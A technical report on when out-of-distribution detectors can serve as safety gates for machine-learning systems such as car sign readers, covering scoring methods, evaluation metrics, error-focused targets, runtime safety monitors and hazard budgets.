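# When an out-of-distribution detector can be trusted as a safety control

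## How a detector gates a decision

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning system in use is unlike the data used to develop the system. It is needed because most classifiers have a fixed list of answers and return one for any input. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give the example of a model trained on certain types of skin lesion. In a clinic, it may receive a picture of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, and it will still output one of the lesions it knows, often with high confidence.

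An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the reference data, which is usually the training set. An in-distribution input, or ordinary input, comes from the same distribution as the reference data. A detector gives every input a number, the OOD score. Papers differ on the score's sign, but in this report a higher score means a more unusual input.

### From input to fallback

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car whose classifier reads European road signs and is shown a Chinese one. The Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain, the written conditions under which a system is designed to work. The classifier first turns the camera image into a list of features, often about a thousand numbers that summarise the picture. From these it computes the logits, one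 number for each sign it knows. Its answer is the sign with the largest logit, which is bound to be wrong here because the classifier knows only European signs.

The detector runs alongside the classifier. It takes the classifier's logits or features, computes the OOD score and compares it with a threshold that the engineers set beforehand. If the score is below the threshold, the classifier's answer passes unchanged to the part of the car that plans its driving. If the score is above it, the detector raises an alarm and a fallback begins. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) lists the usual fallbacks: prompting a person to intervene, moving to a safe state, or declining to predict. For example, the car might discard the sign reading and slow down.

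A gate is a detector whose alarm blocks or replaces the system's decision. Other detectors only log the unusual input for an engineer to look at later, while the car drives on. Trusting a gate requires much stronger evidence than trusting a detector that only logs, even if both use the same calculation.

A gate's false alarms change what the system does, whereas false alarms that are only logged waste an engineer's time. If a car reads 600 ordinary signs an hour and its gate wrongly flags 5% of them, the car falls back to braking 30 times an hour, and unnecessary braking is itself dangerous.

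Misses also matter more when the detector is a gate, because people have usually come to rely on it by the time it misses something. They may have approved the car for more roads or removed a human check because the safety case (the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe) depends on the gate to stop bad decisions. A miss can then leave the system worse off than if it had no detector, which isn't true of a detector that only logs. Hodge and colleagues warn against treating detection accuracy as a level of safety, since a system that fails 1% of the time can still cause serious hazards. They add that a system may handle an unusual input safely.

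A detector also has to be tested differently for logging than for gating. An engineer reading a log can start from the highest scores and read down until the entries stop being useful, so the detector only needs to rank inputs well. A gate acts at one threshold, so only its errors at that threshold matter.

### Three ways to compute a score

The most widely used scores are "post-hoc", meaning engineers can compute them on a trained classifier without retraining it. *SABRE* (2026) divides them into scores computed from the classifier's output and scores computed from the geometry of its features. Three early scores cover the basic ideas, and most current methods are based on them.

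Suppose a classifier distinguishes three kinds of sign using only two features. Input A is a normal stop sign, and input B is a kind of input that was not in the classifier's training data.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10, 2, 1 | 5, −3, −4 |
| Features | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Softmax score | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Energy score | −10.0 | −5.0 |
| Mahalanobis score | 1 | 16 |

**Highest softmax probability.** The softmax function turns logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to one:

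pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The score is one minus the largest of these probabilities, so it is high when the classifier gives no class a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and they also described its weakness. Exponentials grow fast, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a probability close to 1. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average "confidence" of 91%. The score still separated that noise from real digits fairly well, because the digits tended to get even higher probabilities. The probability is misleading on its own and is informative only when compared with the probabilities for ordinary inputs.

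In the invented case, the score can't distinguish A from B. Every logit of B is exactly 5 lower than the matching logit of A. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both inputs get a top probability of 0.9995.

**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept the information that softmax discards. In its simplest form their score is

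E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest term dominates the sum of exponentials, so the energy is roughly the negative of the largest logit. Strong evidence for any class therefore makes the energy low. The energies of A and B now differ by 5 units.

The logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. On ordinary inputs, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so they partly cancel in the sum. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with one image from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, on which they trained the network) and one from SVHN (photographs of house numbers, which the network was not trained on). The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99 respectively, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the softmax score let through 51% of OOD images on average across six test collections,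 and the energy score let through 33%.

**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went one step back in the network, to the features. From the training data they compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each class, and one covariance matrix C, shared by all classes, which describes how features spread around those means. For an input with features h, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that spread:

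M(x) = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Suppose the stop-sign class has its mean at (0, 0) and the other class means are far away. Inputs A and B are both 2 units from the stop-sign mean, A along the first feature and B along the second. Ordinary inputs vary widely in the first feature (variance 4) and little in the second (variance 0.25), with no correlation between them. A's squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore 2²/4 = 1, which is typical, while B's is 2²/0.25 = 16.

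Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the OOD inputs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the softmax score missed 67.5% of them, the plain Mahalanobis score 45.5%, and their full method 3.6%. The full method also changes each input slightly and adds up scores from several layers. Its result needs some care because the weights on those scores were fitted on validation samples. Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) object in *MM++* that fitting such weights requires a stand-in set of OOD inputs and biases the detector towards that kind of anomaly. Someone building a gate for unknown conditions may have no suitable set.

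The formula also assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud in feature space and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein found that many strong networks violate this assumption badly. They tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on NINCO, a difficult OOD test set. The score missed 58.2% of OOD images on one network and 31.3% on a less accurate one. It failed because images with short feature vectors received low scores whether they were ordinary or not. Black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the plain score can pass the image that a dead camera would send. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length before computing the distance improved detection consistently across 44 networks.

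Current research still builds on these three. *TriScore* (2026) keeps the energy formula but first subtracts each class's average logit, because some classes get large logits whatever the input. *MM++* joins length-scaled features from several layers and computes one Mahalanobis distance over all of them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture and training set but different training methods. Softmax-based scores ranked low on average. Several of the top detectors reshape the network's internal activations and then typically apply the energy score. No detector was best on every network, so a published miss rate describes a particular score on a particular network.

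### Counting the errors

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **OOD input** | Correct alarm: the fallback takes over | Miss: the system acts on an answer it should not trust |
| **Ordinary input** | False alarm: the fallback interrupts a sound decision | Correct acceptance: the system carries on |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Most papers also report the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of ordinary inputs pass. This share is usually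 called FPR95, though a plainer name is the miss rate at 5% false alarms.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so two detectors can have the same AUROC but perform very differently at the threshold in use. For example, detector 1 might score 80% of OOD inputs above all 100 ordinary inputs and the other 20% below all of them. Detector 2 might score every OOD input above 80 of the ordinary inputs and below the other 20. In both cases, a random OOD input scores higher than a random ordinary one 80% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.80.

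| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| OOD inputs missed when 5% of ordinary inputs raise an alarm | 20% | 100% |
| Ordinary inputs flagged when the detector misses at most 5% of OOD inputs | 100% | 20% |

Detector 2 catches nothing when used as a gate with 5% false alarms. If the operator can accept 20% false alarms, it catches everything and is a better choice than Detector 1.

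Real detectors show milder versions of this. On the house numbers, Liu and colleagues measured a slightly higher AUROC for the softmax score than for energy (0.919 against 0.910), but at 5% false alarms softmax missed 48.5% and energy 35.6%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, on the same pair of image collections and found an AUROC of 0.899. That would count as "good" on a rough scale in Hendrycks and Gimpel, which they call debatable, yet the detector missed 50.9% of the house numbers at 5% false alarms. For this reason Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat the threshold as a "safety-critical design choice" that evaluations should not leave out.

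The last two rows of the table also explain why FPR95 figures from different papers can be misread. "FPR" stands for false positive rate, and papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues count ordinary inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, and FPR95 is the miss rate at 5% false alarms. Other papers count OOD inputs as positive, so a false positive is an ordinary input that raises an alarm, and FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Detector 1 has an FPR95 of 20% under the first convention and 100% under the second, and Detector 2 has the reverse. A reader who mixes the two conventions would pick the wrong detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in use, as well as papers that never state which one they follow. AUROC is the same under both, so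 comparing AUROC values doesn't reveal the mismatch.

### Kinds of shift

Error rates also depend on which OOD inputs the testers chose, and two distinctions help to describe them.

The right response to an alarm may depend on what has changed. In a covariate shift, inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images has to recognize stop signs at night. In a semantic shift, the content itself is new, as when a car encounters a type of sign that did not exist when its developers collected the data. A classifier may still read a slightly blurred sign correctly, in which case an alarm causes disruption without preventing an error. But it cannot classify a new type of sign correctly, however confident it is, because the correct answer is not among its possible outputs. Hodge and colleagues conclude that a system may need to respond differently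 to the two kinds of shift, and that its monitors should be able to tell them apart.

The second distinction is how far the input lies from the reference data. For the road-sign classifier, an unknown sign with a familiar shape and colours is near-OOD, and a close-up of tree bark is far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles, then tested it on tweets and weblogs. The softmax score separated tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.80. For weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, the AUROC was 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

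Newer methods have not closed the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD detection. *BootOOD* (2025) cites large evaluations in which post-hoc scores stop improving once the OOD inputs resemble the known classes in meaning. In experiments by Krumpl and colleagues, the category of OOD test set (near, far and two more artificial kinds) explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than the detector, the network or the pairing of the two. A low miss rate on far-OOD images is therefore weak evidence that a gate will catch the main hazard, an unfamiliar sign that looks almost like a familiar one.

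## Defining what the detector must catch

Before anyone can test a detector, someone has to write down which inputs it should flag. "Unusual inputs" is too vague, because engineers use the phrase for three different things: inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD), inputs unlike the training data, and inputs on which the model gives a wrong answer. A detector can be good at catching one of these and nearly useless at catching another.

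### Three targets in one sign reader

For example, a car's makers might approve its sign reader for motorways only, in any weather. The training photographs come from motorways and country roads, and few of them show snow. Each sign in the table falls under exactly one target.

| What the camera sees | Outside the ODD | Unlike the training data | Model errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean 60 km/h sign on a country road, read as 60 | Yes | No | No |
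| A 60 sign on a motorway, half covered in snow, read as 60 | No | Yes | No |
| A clean 60 sign on a motorway in daylight, read as 80 | No | No | Yes |

Real training sets also extend beyond the ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,212 training images of airport runways with the ODD of a camera-based landing system and found that only about 64% of the images fell inside it.

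The three targets can also coincide, as they do for the Chinese sign in the European car. Hodge and colleagues add two less obvious cases, both inside the ODD. The model may fail to learn a rare sign because too few training images show it, or it may fail to learn a sign because of its developers' choice of training settings. They call both cases OOD with respect to the model, so even within safety engineering the term covers some ordinary model errors.

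Each target needs different measurements. A monitor can check whether the car is inside its ODD by applying written rules to readings from a satellite receiver, a clock and a rain sensor. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify such rules. To find inputs unlike the training data, a monitor has to compare the image with the training images. To find model errors, it needs evidence from inside the model or from the model's output, because one model may misread an image that another reads correctly.

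By this classification, the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores are error detectors, although most papers call them OOD detectors. They depend on both the input and how the model processes it, so a high score can mean either that the sign is strange or that the model has misinterpreted a normal one.

### Judging a gate by the errors it stops

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that only model errors matter for a gate. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

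D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A model's scope is the set of inputs x for which its output matches the correct answer, Ω(x). Any input outside this set is out-of-model-scope, and an ideal gate would raise an alarm on those inputs and no others. The set changes whenever the developers retrain the model, but an ideal OOD detector depends only on the training data, so it would be the same for every model trained on that data.

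Researchers took up OOD detection because networks usually do well on familiar data and worse on other data. Guérin and colleagues accept this but regard unusualness as a proxy for error that produces both false alarms and misses. Even a perfect OOD detector rejects the snowy sign that the model reads correctly and accepts the clean sign that the model misreads as 80.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) status is a proxy for network error, and it has no clear boundary. In one experiment, brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in steps lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in the images marks the step at which they become OOD. But for any image with a known label, we can check whether the network's answer is right.

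To measure how much this matters, they took three ordinary image collections and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Testing two networks on every pairing gave 54 scenarios. They simulated a perfect OOD detector from the known labels and counted how many of each network's errors it would stop.

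Even when the OOD images showed new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. Better OOD detection could not remove these failures, because the detector was already perfect at that task.

The 7% figure shouldn't be carried over to a real system, because it depends on how many OOD inputs the test contains. Suppose a sign reader misreads 2% of familiar signs and all signs of a new type. In a test with 5,000 signs of each kind, a perfect OOD detector stops 5,000 of 5,100 errors, or 98%. On a road where 100 of 10,000 signs are new, the reader makes 100 errors on new signs and 198 on familiar ones, so the same detector stops 34% of the errors. OOD inputs are usually much rarer in use than in benchmarks, so a benchmark can greatly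 understate the share of errors that such a gate would let through.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors on the 54 scenarios, and the ranking depended on whether the target was OOD inputs or the network's errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside them, was clearly the best at catching errors but did not stand out on OOD inputs. A team choosing a detector by its OOD results might have passed it over.

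The target also affects how to build a detector. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Unlike an OOD detector, an error detector should not treat those images as ordinary. Leaving misclassified training images out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The gain is small, but it requires no extra computation at run time.

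*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects that four separate fields study failure detection, each with its own metrics and baselines. It also rejects as unrealistic the assumption that failures come only from new classes and never from changes in how familiar things look. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection generally did worse at finding a model's errors.

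Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give an example of the trade-off in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They trained two classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, and used handwritten digits as OOD inputs. The classifier trained on images with patches pasted in from other images was better at recognising the digits as OOD, but its confidence was worse at predicting its mistakes on ordinary photographs. They propose computing two scores, one for detecting OOD inputs and one for detecting mistakes, and accepting an answer only if both pass their thresholds. This helped clearly with far-OOD inputs but only marginally with near-OOD ones.

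Guérin also co-authored the framework by Dario and colleagues, which keeps a separate monitor for each of the three targets instead of replacing them all with error detection. The framework still scores every monitor by the model errors it stops. The field seems to be settling on errors as the measure of success, and on unusualness as one of several signs that an error is likely.

### Why the usual scores do not measure unusualness

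Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also criticize this practice, but they keep the goal of finding inputs from a different distribution and argue that the usual scores cannot achieve it. Feature distance measures whether an input produces unfamiliar features in the network. Uncertainty measures whether the network's prediction is split among the labels it was trained on. An input from a different distribution can still produce familiar features and a confident prediction.

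In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from trucks by their fur, ears and legs, which dogs also have. Its training didn't reward it for learning what distinguishes dogs from cats, so the features of the two largely overlapped. If a dog and a cat produce the same features, no formula applied to those features can separate them.

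They call this part of the error irreducible, and estimate it by training a simple linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and OOD images. A real detector never gets to train on the OOD images it must catch. On a difficult near-OOD set, even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. The best possible detector might do better than a linear classifier, so the true irreducible error could be somewhat lower. But the gap shrank very slowly as networks grew, so developers can't rely on larger models to close it.

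The rest of the error comes from not knowing which features matter. When Li, Lu and colleagues used the OOD images to pick the most informative directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that worked best for one OOD set worsened detection on others.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 settings with three network architectures. A classifier trained with OOD labels could separate the OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels closed the gap. The network often contains the information needed, but a builder who doesn't know the threat can't tell where to look.

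Using OOD examples to teach a model an extra class for "anything else" is worthwhile for hazards the safety team can name, such as a particular foreign sign, but gives little protection against those the team can't name. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

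Uncertainty scores can flag ordinary images and miss OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network is rightly uncertain which label to give. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the common uncertainty scores missed more than 60% of OOD images on average at a 5% false-alarm rate, because the networks were confident about them.

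Modelling the ordinary data more accurately does not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ordinary)

A builder can estimate the denominator of this fraction from the training data, but the numerator depends on what the OOD inputs will look like, which nobody knows in advance. An input that is rare among ordinary inputs may be even rarer among OOD ones, and then its rarity is no reason to raise an alarm.

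### Where the two critiques agree and conflict

Both critiques imply that a good OOD benchmark result is weak evidence of safety. They also agree about mild changes in appearance. Li, Lu and colleagues say that for noisy images, or scans from a different hospital, many users would rather have a model that handles the change than one that flags it. They found that a popular way to improve OOD detection, training a network to be uncertain about a set of outlier images, cut its accuracy on images with changed appearance by more than 10%.

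Li, Lu and colleagues disagree with Guérin and colleagues about what counts as a detector's mistake. When an uncertainty score flags an ordinary photograph that shows several objects, Li, Lu and colleagues count this as a false alarm. Guérin and colleagues would count it as a correct alarm if the network had mislabeled the photograph, which is more likely when it shows several objects.

The reverse happens with a language model that Li, Lu and colleagues tested, whose task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a 5% false-alarm rate, uncertainty scores missed more than 95% of the sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model may have judged many of those pairs correctly, and Guérin and colleagues hold that a gate should let correct answers through. The high miss rate is strong evidence that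 uncertainty does not identify a change of source, but it gives little indication of how many errors would get through.

The two definitions agree on new classes. If a network that wasn't trained on dogs labels a dog "cat", the dog is both an OOD input and a model error. A score computed from features in which dogs and cats overlap will miss it under either definition. Redefining the target as model error makes the test fairer, but it doesn't give the detector any information that the network failed to learn.

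For a gate, Guérin and colleagues make the stronger argument about measurement, because a misread sign can cause a crash whether or not the sign was unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues explain why a gate judged this way may still miss near-OOD errors.

### Flagging unusual inputs that the model gets right

There is still a case for stopping the snowy sign that the model read correctly, because a monitor can check whether an input is unusual without knowing the right answer. Guérin and colleagues point out that error detection is easy to evaluate, since anyone can check the model's answers against labelled data sets. But there are no labels for conditions that nobody has photographed, so the measured error rate doesn't cover them. Dario and colleagues call the model scope a purely theoretical set, because drawing its boundary would require the right answer for every possible input.

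A network may also read a strange input correctly by luck. In the brightness experiment, the network still classified 55% of the images correctly at the third level. If each image is judged separately, an alarm on any of these correctly classified images is a false alarm. But no one would approve a sign reader for conditions in which it is right 55% of the time, and the lucky readings come from the same unreliable process as the wrong ones. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that fits this reasoning, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user has fixed. This definition applies to conditions rather than single images, as an ODD does.

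*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes examining the network's internal representation to detect answers that are right only by luck. It defines "out of model scope" differently from Guérin and colleagues. An input is in scope only if the representation contains the meaningful features on which the network's output normally relies. If those features are absent, the system should discard the output, even if the image looks valid and the network is confident. A sign reader that outputs "60" without representing the digits internally would fail this check even if the sign does show 60. Researchers must first identify the right features, so any error in that analysis would carry over into the check.

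A monitor that reads the network's internals can also fail when the network does. In a runway-detection experiment by Dario and colleagues, such a monitor caught far fewer errors on most corrupted images than a simple check of the image's brightness, colour and texture.

These arguments support flagging unusual inputs only where such inputs are rare. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate on corrupted images because those images are rare. In a country with five months of snow, a gate that rejects every snowy sign would put the car into its fallback for much of the winter. The makers would do better to collect photographs of snowy signs and retrain the sign reader, or to remove snow from the ODD and say so.

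### Training a detector to predict failure

A builder who wants the detector to catch errors can train it on errors directly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* for a system that finds people in photographs. They labelled an image "unsafe" if the system missed at least one person in it and "safe" otherwise. They ignored all other objects, such as birds, because missing them was irrelevant to the hazard.

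The detector compares two descriptions of the same image, one from the internal features of the person-finding system and one from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Training adjusts both descriptions to point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. The detector raises an alarm when the angle between them is too large.

The threshold was set for 5% false alarms on ordinary images and kept the same for drawings, paintings and other shifted images. The table gives the share of people that the system found in the images the gate accepted.

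| Gate | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Failure predictor | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour OOD score | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |

On ordinary photographs, the failure predictor separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.93, whereas three OOD detectors, including GRAM, scored between 0.52 and 0.54. Guérin and colleagues would predict this gap, because a small or half-hidden person is easy to miss in a normal street scene. Part of the failure predictor's advantage comes from its training labels, which the OOD detectors did not have. A plain classifier trained on the DINO features with the same labels reached 69.1%.

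Most of the advantage disappears on shifted images. The system still missed about two thirds of the people in the images the gate accepted, and two of the OOD scores did better than the failure predictor on sketches. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and novel images, which contradicts its results table. A failure predictor learns from the failures in its training set, so it has to pass the same tests on unfamiliar shifts as any other detector.

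### Monitoring the safety property itself

An error inside the system doesn't always lead to harm, and a monitor can predict the harm directly instead of detecting errors. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) begin with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, which produced movements unlike any in training. The controller still kept the pole upright under many of these settings, so an OOD alarm would have interrupted a system that was working safely.

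A monitor for a small racing car predicts the car's next five positions from its last five. It then computes a safety margin ρ, the smallest predicted distance to any wall minus a required clearance of 0.3 metres. A negative ρ means the car is predicted to come too close. Because predictions can be wrong, the monitor raises an alarm whenever ρ < C, where C is an allowance for error based on how over-optimistic recent predictions were. For example, if the closest predicted distance is 0.5 metres, ρ is 0.2, so the alarm sounds if C is 0.25 but not if C is 0.1.

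The monitor updates C as the car drives, a technique called adaptive conformal prediction. C grows after a prediction error larger than it allowed for and shrinks otherwise. Under any shift, the method guarantees that C is large enough at a chosen rate, 90% in these experiments, when averaged over a long run, but it gives no guarantee for a particular moment. In the experiments, the share of safe time steps dropped suddenly at difficult points such as sharp corners, where a driver would most want the guarantee. Lin and colleagues also retrain the position predictor on cases it got badly wrong.

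The monitor was tested on a small car with five of its 21 laser distance readings missing, and on a simulated race car surrounded by up to five other vehicles when training had included only one.

| Monitor | Missing readings: violations caught | Missing readings: alarms correct | More vehicles: violations caught | More vehicles: alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
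| With adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| With allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

The full method caught nearly all violations, on average almost the full five steps ahead. On the crowded track, about four in ten alarms were false. The method also assumed that the monitor had error-free knowledge of the map, the car's state and every obstacle, which would rarely be true on a road. If a camera system misses a pedestrian, the monitor computes a safe distance to everything else and raises no alarm. Direct monitoring can therefore catch failures in a planner or a controller, but not in the perception system that supplies its inputs.

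A model's errors can sometimes be measured soon after it makes them. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) studies models that predict where other road users will go, which the car can check against their actual positions a second later. It defines an OOD event as a lasting change in the statistics of these prediction errors, and aims to minimize the detection delay at a given false-alarm rate. A sign reader has no such feedback, because the car gets no later measurement showing that the sign said 60.

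### A template for the requirement

A written requirement should start from one hazard and name the errors that lead to it. If the hazard is speeding through roadworks, for example, reading an 80 sign as 60 is not one of those errors. The requirement should separately list the conditions that must raise an alarm even when the reading is correct, so that testers do not count those alarms as false.

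The definition should also specify the reference data. Balachandran tested a detector on office documents with memos as the "OOD" class and got an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The memos were still in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as in-distribution. After deleting the memos and retraining the classifier, Balachandran measured 0.911 on the same class.

The example below is for the motorway sign reader. The numerical limits are blank because they have to come from a risk analysis.

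| Item | Entry for the sign reader |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car drives through motorway roadworks too fast because it misreads a 60 km/h sign. |
| Model | This version of the sign reader. Retraining it reopens the requirement. |
| Outside the ODD | A separate monitor uses satellite position and a map to detect that the car has left the motorway. |
| Errors to catch | Any reading above 60 when the sign shows 60, including confident readings of clean signs. |
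| Unusual inputs to catch even if the reading is correct | Signs more than half hidden by snow or dirt, sign types missing from the reader's list, and images from a faulty camera. |
| Inputs to let through | Correct readings of clean, wet or slightly blurred signs, by day and by night. |
| Not covered | Signs that the car's cameras fail to locate. They never reach this gate and need their own requirement. |
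| Reference data | The named training and calibration sets. No sign type that serves as "new" in a test may appear in either. |
| Deadline | The alarm comes early enough for the car to slow to 60 before the roadworks begin. |
| Limits | At most __% of the listed errors missed, at most __% of the listed unusual inputs missed, and at most __ false alarms per hour of driving. |
| Fallback | The car slows to 60 and asks the driver to confirm the limit. |

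## Setting tolerable rates of misses and false alarms

The sign reader's requirement left its numerical limits blank. The sign reader's makers can derive the limit on misses from a hazard budget, the highest rate of undetected harmful failures they will accept. The limit on false alarms depends on how bad a needless fallback is compared with a failure.

### From harm per hour to failures per decision

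Safety rules usually limit harm per hour of use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, ties the limit to severity. Under its *AC 25.1309-1B*, a failure that significantly reduces safety margins may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about once in a billion for one that kills several. The FAA intends these numbers to supplement engineering judgment, and meeting them is not always enough to show compliance.

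A misread sign rarely injures anyone, so the makers have to convert a limit on harm into a limit on misreadings. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examine how ISO 21448 does this. ISO 21448 is the standard for cars that cause danger without any part breaking down. Its example splits the tolerable rate of harm into four factors:

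harm rate = rate of hazardous behaviour × chance of a dangerous situation × chance that nobody regains control × chance of serious injury

The makers estimate the last three factors and solve for the first. Suppose they accept one injury from misread signs per million hours of driving, and one in 10,000 undetected harmful misreadings leads to an injury. The car may then make one such misreading every 100 hours. At 600 signs an hour, that is about 17 per million decisions.

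Putze and colleagues find three faults in the standard's example. Its formula makes each probability depend only on the step before it, rather than on everything earlier in the chain. The formula also covers a single cause, although most harms have several. Finally, the standard treats the probabilities as known from field data, but they depend on the car. A car that uses motorways more often follows more trucks, for instance, so it is more likely to meet ice falling from a truck's roof. Their replacement adds up the probabilities of all known chains of events that lead to the harm. For the sign reader, this means that the 17 per million has to cover harmful misreadings from every cause.

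### The budget for one decision

The rate of undetected harmful failures per decision is

H = s · f · m + H₀

Here s is the share of inputs that are OOD, f is the chance that the model fails harmfully on such an input, and m is the chance that the detector misses such a failure. H₀ is the rate of undetected harmful failures on ordinary inputs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) splits the rate of hazardous driving behaviour in the same way, into how often a trigger occurs and the chance of hazardous behaviour given the trigger. It warns that ignoring dependencies between the parts can invalidate the result.

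In the following invented case, 0.1% of inputs are OOD, and the model fails harmfully on 30% of those. The detector misses 20% of OOD inputs, whether or not the model fails on them, and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary inputs.

| | Per million decisions |
|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 1,000 |
| Harmful failures on OOD inputs | 300 |
| Of these, missed | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 240 |
| OOD inputs flagged that the model would have handled safely | 560 |
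| Ordinary inputs flagged | 49,950 |
| All alarms | 50,750 |

The 60 missed failures amount to 6 per 100,000 decisions, more than three times the budget of 17 per million. To find the miss rate that a budget B permits, the makers rearrange the formula:

m ≤ (B − H₀) / (s · f)

If the model never failed on ordinary signs, the detector could miss at most 17 of the 300 failures on OOD inputs, or about 6%. If 10 harmful misreadings of ordinary signs per million decisions also get through, the detector can miss only 7, or about 2%. If 20 get through, even a perfect OOD detector can't meet the budget, and the makers have to improve the sign reader.

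Satellite navigation uses the same kind of sum. A receiver can't observe its own position error, so a monitor checks the signals and warns the pilot when the position may be wrong. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines integrity risk as the probability that the error exceeds a set limit while the system counts as available and no effective warning arrives in time. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) computes this probability for fault-free operation and for each fault, weights each case by its likelihood, and adds the results, plus an allowance for faults the receiver does not monitor. A budget for a sign reader needs a similar allowance for shifts nobody has tested.

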